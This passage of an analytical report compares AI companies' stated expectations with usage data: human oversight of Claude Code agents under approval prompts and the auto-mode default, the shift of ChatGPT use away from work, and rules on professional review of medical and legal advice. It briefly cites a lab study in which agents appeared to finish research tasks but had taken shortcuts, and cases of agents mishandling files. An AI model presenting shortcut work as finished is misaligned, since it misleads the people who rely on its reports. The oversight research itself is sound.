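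Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggested that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The drop is only indirect evidence against the idea that people will be present when it matters most, because simple tasks can also have high stakes. Changing one line in a payment system, for example, could be very costly. The main text gives no figure for human involvement in the irreversible calls, which would have been the most direct test of the August 2025 principle.

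The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could also be much higher than 0.8%, because Anthropic sampled calls rather than jobs, and a long job contributes many calls. If an agent makes 99 calls to look up records and draft a message, then sends the message with its hundredth, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, even though every job it does includes an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledged that its sample over-represents work with many steps.

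### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) looks at decisions instead of prompts. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each one as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution covered choices such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

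On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarized this as "people decide what to build, and the agent decides how to build it". Ten months earlier, the company had written that people should control *how* an agent pursues their goals. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because choosing an approach counts as planning here. But the commands and file changes that required approval count as execution, and Claude made about 80% of execution decisions while Claude Code still requested approval by default.

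A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average. Even when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions themselves, Claude took about eight actions per turn. Users whom the classifier rated as experts got 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output from each prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. The people best able to check Claude's work therefore had about five times as much output to check per prompt.

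Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. The expertise rating depended partly on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it. The result is therefore some evidence that steering is associated with success, though an expert who framed the task well might have succeeded without correcting anything.

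I put less weight on the 70% figure. Picking the first of three approaches Claude proposed is a planning decision, but a much smaller one than designing the approach. The study also excluded non-interactive use, in which software runs Claude Code without a person taking part. Anthropic described this as a substantial share of activity, so the human share of decisions across everything Claude Code does must be lower, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

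### The default changes

Anthropic had been reducing the number of prompts for some time. In October 2025, its *Beyond permission prompts* introduced features that set boundaries within which Claude could work freely. The company later added auto mode, an optional setting in which an automated check reviews actions in the user's place. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic still called the prompts "a safe default", but complained that with them "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". A user who has walked away isn't reviewing every step. These product announcements indicated how use would change better than the statements of principle did.

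Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless users or their administrators had chosen otherwise. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's main argument was that approval prompts no longer made people review Claude's actions. Users approved 97% of the prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking through by reflex. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

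An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless and sensible, a perfectly careful person will approve those 97. The rate doesn't show whether people refused the right 3%. Anthropic accepted that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also ran a controlled test in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, while the automated check stopped far more of them. The test is better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate, although the testers were not protecting their own code.

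Many of the 39% of plans that users rejected were probably sent back for revision, since turning down a plan is an ordinary way of asking for a better one. People who ask for a plan may also care more about the approach than other users do. Even so, the 36-point gap is hard to explain unless users give plans more thought than single commands. The announcement doesn't include the number of sessions with a plan, so we can't tell how much of Claude Code's work gets this closer attention.

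A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, the new default may have added supervision, though only by software. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly approving actions and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real".

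The change fits awkwardly with the August 2025 principle. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. It also warns in its documentation against replacing review with auto mode on sensitive operations. Under the old default, users saw a prompt before nearly every change, including the important ones. Now they have to recognise for themselves that a task is sensitive and arrange to review it, often before they know which steps it will involve.

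The new default also encourages Claude to carry on with a task rather than pause to ask what the user meant, except where the user's instructions rely on such questions. Six months before the default changed, Anthropic had described these questions as an important safety property and urged other developers to train models to ask them. If Claude now asks less often, one of the better arguments that people remained involved is weaker. Anthropic could show whether it does by repeating the February measurements under the new default.

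### Steering, or less checking?

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Plan Mode, in which Claude sets out its whole plan before acting, shifts users' attention from individual steps to the overall strategy, and that strategy is where users most want to exercise judgement. The 70% share of planning decisions, the rejected plans and the rising interruptions are all consistent with this account.

The alternative is that people now oversee agents less, and planning is the part they still do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. If they are right, steering cannot replace checking for long, because people who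 stop reading the work gradually lose the knowledge they need to steer. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it is more a reason to expect a decline in oversight than a measurement of one.

If oversight has moved, we would expect people to plan carefully, watch at least the longer runs and look hardest at the riskiest actions. If it has thinned, we would expect them to approve risky actions along with safe ones and feel confident about work they haven't properly examined.

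The evidence on planning favours Anthropic. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits on agents in advance, drafted plans with them and broke large jobs into small pieces that were easier to check. Some of this work happens in settings and instruction files, so a count of approvals would miss it. But several developers then assumed the agent had followed the plan, and reviewed the plan instead of the code.

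Rules set in advance may also work less well than people hope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either per-action approval or automated review. Yan also found that a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. These results cast doubt both on returning to approval prompts and on replacing them with up-front steering.

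The idea of intervention has the least support when it comes to watching agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely monitored agents as they worked, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Some found it inefficient to redirect an agent midway, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. An interruption rate of 9% of turns is compatible with this. The interviewees mostly delegated small, quick tasks, which made monitoring less necessary, but that reason doesn't apply to a 45-minute run. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so other workplaces may differ.

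The evidence on risky actions is mixed. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code, and surveyed another 115. Participants said their decisions depended on an action's scope and risk and on whether it fitted the task. They set stricter limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions, much as Anthropic's principle would predict. They also said trust and time pressure affected how closely they checked actions. Salerno and colleagues warned that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so a tool that learns from past approvals could learn the wrong thing.

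*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey with less flattering results, asked 203 users of coding agents about the code they received and the actions they approved. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. However, the 61% would include anyone who often approved only harmless file reads without close review.

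Two other results from Wu and colleagues are more worrying. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more, but knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to make people careful. The autonomy developers gave the agent also varied much more between developers than between kinds of development work. If people matched their supervision to the stakes, we would expect the type of work to matter more, though two tasks of the same type can carry very different risks. The sample was not representative, since the team recruited through social media and a paid survey platform and discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions.

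Surveys and interviews depend on what people notice about themselves, but in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people in a laboratory as they completed short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts at these tasks.

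Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 attempts. In 40 they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 they recognised the defect. Most of the attempts that fell short between these steps did so because the checks were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 34 of the 43 attempts that failed, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

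When people fixed a hidden defect, they spent a larger share of the time *not* typing than when they missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Usage logs record activity, so Anthropic's February figures count an interruption as engagement, but five minutes of careful reading leaves almost no trace in them. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people more skilled in Python fixed more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. This doesn't support Anthropic's suggestion that experienced Claude Code users might have better instincts for when to step in, although a laboratory study of 36 people doing short exercises can't settle the question.

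*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 real-world reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or poorly informed user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information about what the action would do (some reports involved both). The prompts typically showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could approve something harmful. These numbers don't show that switching off prompts makes accidents more likely, because they don't include sessions that went well.

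The studies suggest that people still decide the goal and much of the plan but now do little checking of individual actions. The evidence from outside Anthropic is weakest for the intermediate role it describes, in which an experienced user monitors the agent and intervenes when necessary. The outside papers are also not fully independent of one another, because Samir Passi co-wrote both the Microsoft interview study and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues.

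### From programmers to everyone else

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents, including Claude Code, perform ordinary research tasks. Agents sometimes appeared to have finished a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The team found these problems by examining outputs and records afterwards, using their expertise to recognise unacceptable methods. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

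Programmers are better placed than most people to meet those conditions. In February, Anthropic wrote that software is unusually well suited to this style of supervision because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. It cautioned that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, so trust could grow more slowly there.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from the following week, people on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode by default in most Claude apps, whether or not that trust had developed. Anthropic said it had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the figures it published, including the 97% and the 39%, are for Claude Code alone. Someone using Claude to prepare accounts or organise medical records may have no equivalent of a test suite, and the announcement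 has no data on how often such users reject a plan, interrupt the agent or check what it has done.

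## ChatGPT: a work tool used mostly outside work

Most people who use AI are not programmers, and the largest record of what they do with it comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion users by August. OpenAI has often described ChatGPT in terms of work, but only about a third of messages on its individual plans are now related to work. Whether OpenAI's statements failed to predict this use depends on what it said before it had the data and which customers it meant.

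### What OpenAI expected before ChatGPT

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API and gave developers access to GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the first two years. Staff had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, but the hundreds of actors they stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some wanted to promote dubious medical products through spam, and others to role-play racist fantasies.

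The wrong expectation affected the safeguards. Earlier influence operations had used long misleading texts written by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts could be the greater risk. The company also admitted that it had first viewed GPT-3 as an "internal research artifact" and had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have.

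OpenAI wrote that it hadn't anticipated some kinds of misuse and hadn't expected others to be so common. Its focus on influence operations doesn't by itself show that it forecast badly, since a company may reasonably prepare for the worst misuse instead of the most common.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", to get feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026), OpenAI's guide for businesses, says the release mostly targeted a small group of AI researchers and enthusiasts. Within months ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. OpenAI hadn't built it for the general public, so the original plan contained no forecast of how the public would use it.

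### How OpenAI described ChatGPT

In May 2023, Sam Altman wrote in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that people could use OpenAI's models to organise, summarise or generate text, a description that covers both work and personal use. He was more specific about attention, telling senators at the hearing that OpenAI had no advertising-based business model and wasn't trying to get people to use its products more. He said the company was so short of chips that it would have loved people to use its products less. In August 2025, OpenAI's post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks.

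OpenAI's message to businesses was mainly about productivity. In the guide, OpenAI said that ChatGPT was increasingly functioning as "an operating system for daily work" and that "AI is augmenting expertise, not replacing it". OpenAI posted the guide on 22 January 2026 but evidently wrote it in mid-2025, since it puts ChatGPT's launch "just two and a half years ago" and its chart of weekly users stops in July 2025.

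The guide includes usage data from business accounts. OpenAI used classifiers to sort the messages each department sent in its first 90 days on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. In OpenAI's PDF of the guide, the share of messages that involve writing ranges from 14% for engineers to 50% for communications and administrative staff. Programming makes up 42% of engineers' messages, and personal advice and self-care make up at most 2% in any department. People given ChatGPT by their employer seem to use it for their jobs, at least in the first three months.

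The claim about augmentation has much less support. A topic label shows that someone asked for help with code, but not whether the person worked through the problem with ChatGPT or had ChatGPT solve it. The guide's example prompts don't show this either, because OpenAI made them up for illustration.

### The study of consumer messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of ChatGPT's internal data. It covers the consumer product from its launch to July 2025. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation that circulates economists' working papers, published it in September 2025. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and David Deming, a labour economist at Harvard, was a co-author.

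*What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the team sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations to study what people do with ChatGPT. The messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans between May 2024 and July 2025. Software removed personally identifying information before a language model labelled each message, and the researchers saw only the labels. To compare occupations, they used what Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* calls a data clean room, in which an outside vendor held the data and ran only queries approved in advance.

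The classifier used up to ten earlier messages as context, as Deming explained in his newsletter, and labeled the latest message according to whether it was likely to be part of someone's work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses the same kind of classifier on a public set of conversations, reprints the instructions. They give "Rewrite this HR complaint" as the example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as the example of non-work.

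The classifier had no information about the user's job. If a dermatology nurse asked about ice and pimples on behalf of a patient but didn't say so, the message would count as non-work. Homework also counts as non-work under this wording, and tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all messages. The non-work share therefore includes a lot of studying, and probably some paid work that the classifier couldn't recognise. These errors matter less for the trend, unless people began mentioning their jobs much less often.

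Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages multiplied by 3.4 over that year and non-work messages by eight, so OpenAI could truthfully report rapid growth at work even as work's share of messages fell. Deming also found that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, and the rest came from newcomers with different interests.

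The team also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting output such as an email or code, and "expressing" means neither. Across the whole sample, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. (Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* gives 52%, 35% and 14%, which appears to describe the end of the period, since Deming gives 52% asking for July 2025.) Among work messages, 56% were doing.

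The "doing" category differs from "automation" in Anthropic's data. Someone who asks for a draft, then a shorter one, then a friendlier one has sent three "doing" messages, but Anthropic would probably count the conversation as augmentation. In about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they already had, for example by editing, summarising or translating it. The 56% therefore can't show whether ChatGPT replaces work or assists with it.

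Deming told the Harvard Gazette in *The fear* (2025) that the results were "more wholesome and practical" than he had expected, but "not a very good story for those predicting huge productivity gains". The second remark needs some caution because the study excludes business accounts, so it can't show how companies use ChatGPT. It also doesn't cover software built on OpenAI's API.

### The figures for 2026

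OpenAI has continued the measurements in Signals, a series of public datasets it launched in February 2026. The October release covers July 2024 to September 2026, with a million messages a month from adults on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work's share fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over those 27 months. The table compares the new series with the NBER study.

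| Share of consumer messages | NBER study, mid-2024 | NBER study, mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 53% | 73% | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| Writing | 34% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | About 29% | About 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | Nearly 12% | 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Each of the two series shows a large shift away from work use over its own period. If the two are joined, non-work use appears to fall from 73% in 2025 to 67.8% in 2026, but this drop may come entirely from the change of series, because the October release used a larger sample than earlier ones and restated the figures for earlier months.

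Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness, has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025. Rijo (2026) found in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. The share of requests from adults under 25 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled, though only to 2.7%.

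Some work has probably moved elsewhere, as it did when programmers left Claude's chat window for Claude Code. Signals excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the share of technical help has fallen by almost nine percentage points. But even if every missing technical request was for work, adding back enough to restore technical help to its 2024 share would raise the work share to only about 39%, still well below 51.6%.

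The larger gap in the data is business accounts. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. If every message from business accounts were for work, those accounts would have to send about 36 messages for every 100 sent on individual plans for work to make up half of the combined total. OpenAI reports on organisations separately, and its Signals page for individuals gives no combined figure. It is therefore safe to say that consumer ChatGPT is used mostly outside work, and this is likely but unproven for ChatGPT as a whole.

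OpenAI emphasised work more when it presented the 2026 data. In August it introduced a release under the title "From asking to doing", and wrote that AI was moving "from something people ask to something they put to work". Its main evidence was that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This compares two settings in the same period, so it can't show a shift over time, and the post gives no earlier figure for "doing".

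The falling work share would by itself lower the share of messages that are "doing." If 56% of work messages and 28% of other messages are "doing," and neither rate changes, then a drop in work from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages lowers "doing" from about 42% of the total to 37%. The real rates may have risen since 2025, but the share of "doing" messages declined between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the period Deming's figures cover.

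Independent evidence doesn't support a general shift either. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the NBER paper, analysed conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use dominated in all four countries, and coursework was about as common as work. Information seeking declined only modestly and task delegation did not grow. Expressing did grow, to roughly a fifth of conversations in every country.

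### Emotional use and companionship

Expressing is a broad category that includes greetings and play, so it doesn't measure loneliness or attachment. The closest topic to these in the NBER study, relationships and personal reflection, made up only 1.9% of messages. Deming contrasted this with an article in *Harvard Business Review* that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI.

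The two results come from very different evidence. The article drew on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora, where someone is much more likely to describe an AI that helped them through a divorce than one that translated an email. It also covered generative AI in general, including apps that companies sell as companions.

Surveys can also give much higher figures than logs, because they usually count people rather than messages, as Anthropic's interviews with professionals did. If 1,000 users each send 100 messages a month, and 200 of them each send ten about their feelings, then 20% of users have used ChatGPT for emotional support, but only 2% of messages are about it. Respondents who are asked which use matters most may also rank one conversation after a bereavement above 50 about recipes.

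The logs could also undercount emotional use. The topic classifier gives each message one label, so a frightened question about a lump might count as health advice. Signals leaves out people who have opted out of having their chats used for training, and those with something painful to discuss may opt out more often. Both datasets exclude minors. Given these gaps, the true share could be a few times higher than 1.9%, but emotional support is still unlikely to be the most common use of ChatGPT.

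Anthropic found a similarly low share for Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (June 2025) classified 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations as affective, a category that covers coaching, counselling, relationship advice, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. The 2.9% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 1.9%, because Anthropic counted conversations and used a wider definition. Claude was also not marketed as a companion, so these numbers are weak evidence of how people use products that are.

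Averages don't show how the heaviest users behave, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined in two studies in March 2025. In the first, researchers used classifiers to search nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional engagement was rare overall and concentrated in a small group, including some of the heaviest users of the voice mode. In the second, they randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with it each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less socialising with other people.

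The researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT, so the second result can't show that heavy use causes loneliness. Lonely people may talk to it more. Either way, an average across all users would barely reflect the people most likely to be affected.

The numbers are also large in absolute terms. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to Harvard Gazette, so the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection comes to around 49 million a day. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what percentage of weekly users showed signs of serious distress. The last column applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users.

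| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These estimates are rough. OpenAI cautioned that the conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can change the figures a lot. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would add 800,000 people to the count. It could also miss people who hide their distress. Even if the true numbers were a tenth as large, well over 100,000 people a week would be discussing suicide with a product that OpenAI was selling to businesses as an operating system for work.

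Altman has warned users against treating ChatGPT as a therapist, since the conversations have no legal confidentiality. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* noted his warning alongside the 1.9% figure, but the low share doesn't show that people followed his advice. Most users may never have wanted a therapist, and those who did may have had no other affordable option.

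### Failed forecast, or new description?

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a post about the NBER study, described the result as economic value from "both personal and professional use". It reported only towards the end that about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work, and added that both kinds of use were growing. It left out the starting figure of 53%, so readers of the post couldn't tell how quickly the non-work share had risen. The paper's abstract gives both figures.

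The post also said that asking "shows people value ChatGPT most as an advisor". This infers a lot from a message count, even with OpenAI's remark that users rated these answers highly. People may ask ten quick questions for every report they have ChatGPT draft and still value the report more.

OpenAI seldom presented "a tool for work" as a forecast about consumers. Read that way, it was about half right in mid-2024 and wrong a year later. The guide was for employers, and the data from Enterprise accounts broadly fit its description of tasks. The consumer figures are evidence against the business description only where OpenAI, or a reader, extended it to ChatGPT in general.

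After the study, OpenAI broadened its public description. The report that launched Signals described AI as "not only a workplace tool" and cited studying, creativity and everyday information seeking (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI also kept the work-centred description. It had posted the "operating system" guide a month before that report, four months after its own economists had reported the 70% figure. In October it released the data showing work at 32.2% alongside a post called *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026). The title may be accurate, because the number of work messages and the range of tasks can grow while work's share of messages shrinks, but few people would guess from it that the share was falling.

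OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) calls consumer adoption a "powerful flywheel" that speeds up the arrival of AI at work. On this view, heavy personal use helps the business product. That may be true, but it means that almost any split between work and personal use would fit the company's account.

A guess based on ChatGPT's design would have been more accurate than the work-centred description. ChatGPT is a free text box that answers questions on nearly any subject, at any hour, on a phone. Someone who knew only that might have expected people to use it much like a search engine, and Deming described information-seeking messages as "basically the same thing as Google search". This guess would have missed the even split of 2024, when early adopters were still using ChatGPT heavily for writing and code, but it would have fit every later figure here.

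The statements about attention are harder to judge. ChatGPT now shows ads on its Free and Go plans, where about three-quarters of requests on Free and 57.6% on Go are unrelated to work, according to Rijo. OpenAI has therefore changed the business model that Altman cited to reassure senators in 2023, and it now has a financial reason to want more personal use. This incentive doesn't prove that OpenAI designs ChatGPT to hold people's attention.

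OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and have by then tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI presented this as a benefit, but a product designed to maximise engagement could equally produce the same result, since the message count includes both people who return because the answers help and people who find it hard to stop. To test its August 2025 statement, OpenAI would need to publish how often people leave after doing what they came to do, and whether the heaviest users are better or worse off months later.

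## Medical and legal advice: the professional who is meant to check

Outside work, people ask ChatGPT some questions they would otherwise ask a doctor, a lawyer or an accountant. Some developers have written into their terms that a qualified person should check the output on these subjects. These terms imply that a professional will usually review the advice before anyone relies on it.

### Whom the rules bind

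OpenAI's requirement to involve a licensed professional now applies only to people who build or offer AI tools that advise others. These developers and providers also may not suggest that the AI holds credentials. For automated high-stakes actions, OpenAI requires a human reviewer, who need not be licensed. A company selling a diagnosis app built on GPT therefore probably needs a clinician. A woman who asks ChatGPT whether to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets does not break any of these rules.

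The October 2025 wording left it unclear whether the customer or ChatGPT was providing the advice, and social media users soon claimed that ChatGPT would no longer discuss health or law. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that this was untrue and that the restriction wasn't new, according to TechYes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*. The law firm Baker Donelson advised that the tools would keep answering these questions and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. OpenAI's changelog entry for the November 2026 revision mentions high-stakes uses but not the narrower rule on licensed advice.

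Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain recommendations before they reach someone who might rely on them. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and the training or experience to judge it, plus a licence where the law requires one. Whoever gives the advice must also disclose the use of AI. The policy covers diagnosing a condition, adjusting a dose, advising someone on a specific legal matter, recommending particular investments and preparing a tax return. It exempts general explanations of how a law, an illness or investing works.

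These requirements apply to "anyone who uses our products" to make such a recommendation, and Anthropic counts individuals in the Claude app as users. Read literally, the requirements mean that someone who asks Claude to diagnose them from their own blood test would need a doctor to read the answer before they did. No chat app works like that, so Anthropic presumably means people who pass advice on to others, but the policy doesn't make that explicit.

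Anthropic has changed which uses need professional review before. An older version of its policy required businesses advising consumers to have a professional in the field review all the content first. In 2025, Anthropic clarified that its requirements covered output meant for consumers, not dealings between businesses. Under the 2026 policy, the requirement depends on whether the output advises or decides about a particular individual. A bank whose internal software recommends refusing someone a mortgage now clearly needs a reviewer. Under the 2025 wording, the bank could have argued that it didn't need one because no consumer saw the output.

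*Health Check*, a Microsoft post by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah about health questions to Copilot, ends with a disclaimer that Copilot is "not a substitute for professional medical advice" and isn't intended to diagnose or treat diseases. The disclaimer limits Copilot's intended use, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking.

### Who is asking

The largest usage figures come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a January report that also cites a survey of doctors by the American Medical Association (AMA). *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. For the law, Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms over the summer.

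| Finding | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About healthcare | More than 5% | All ChatGPT messages worldwide | OpenAI |
| Ask about healthcare in a given week | One in four | More than 800 million regular ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| About the user's own health | 46–64%, depending on the country | 15,555 ChatGPT health conversations | *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* |
| About the user's own symptoms, results or conditions | Nearly one in five | Over 500,000 Copilot health conversations, January 2026 | Tolmachev and colleagues |
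| Used AI for at least one purpose | 66% | US physicians, 2024 | AMA, cited by OpenAI |
| Used AI at work | 96% | Summer associates, 2026 | Law360 Pulse, cited by Hicks |

It is easy to lose track of which population a usage figure describes. OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, but Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* applied the figure to Americans alone. OpenAI also reported that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the past three months, but Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) described the survey as one of ChatGPT users. If so, the result is weak evidence about adults in general.

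Phones seem to prompt health questions. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (*It's About Time*, 2025) sampled 37.5 million consumer Copilot conversations from phones and computers and found that health was the top topic on phones at every hour of the day. They published ranks instead of shares, so health could make up 10% of phone conversations or 30%.

The two estimates of the share of health conversations about the user's own health, one in five and roughly half, may differ largely because of definitions. Someone with a new diagnosis can ask how the illness works without mentioning that they have it, and Tolmachev and colleagues accept that their figure may be too low for this reason. Even at the lower share, about 40 million of the roughly 200 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would be asking about their own case, though a share of conversations doesn't translate exactly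 into a share of users.

The surveys of professionals measure their own use of AI. In the AMA survey, 21% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and only 12% used it to help with a diagnosis. A doctor who uses AI to write up a visit isn't checking the advice a patient got from ChatGPT. When lawyers use AI themselves, a professional is involved from the start, but the surveys Hicks cites measure how many use it, not how carefully they read the result.

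There is less evidence on financial advice. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that conversations about investments and medical questions both rose at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Someone who asks that late has little time left to find an accountant, but these figures show only changes in frequency, not how many people rely on Claude for a tax return.

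### Invented citations

Checking rarely leaves a record, but court cases sometimes reveal that nobody checked, because the other side or the judge may notice a precedent that a chatbot invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

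Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of such cases. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, attributed 885 (59%) of the 1,492 US entries then listed to people representing themselves and 587 (39%) to lawyers. The pattern is similar in Britain, where *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64 of 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers or law firms, though the list includes suspected and disputed cases.

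People representing themselves usually had no professional to check the filing, and OpenAI's current policy doesn't require them to find one. A litigant who reads ChatGPT's draft and files it has done all the human review the policy could require. The lawyers' cases are more damaging to the idea behind the rule, because a licensed professional was involved but did not stop invented material from reaching the court. Specialist software didn't always prevent this either. Of the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

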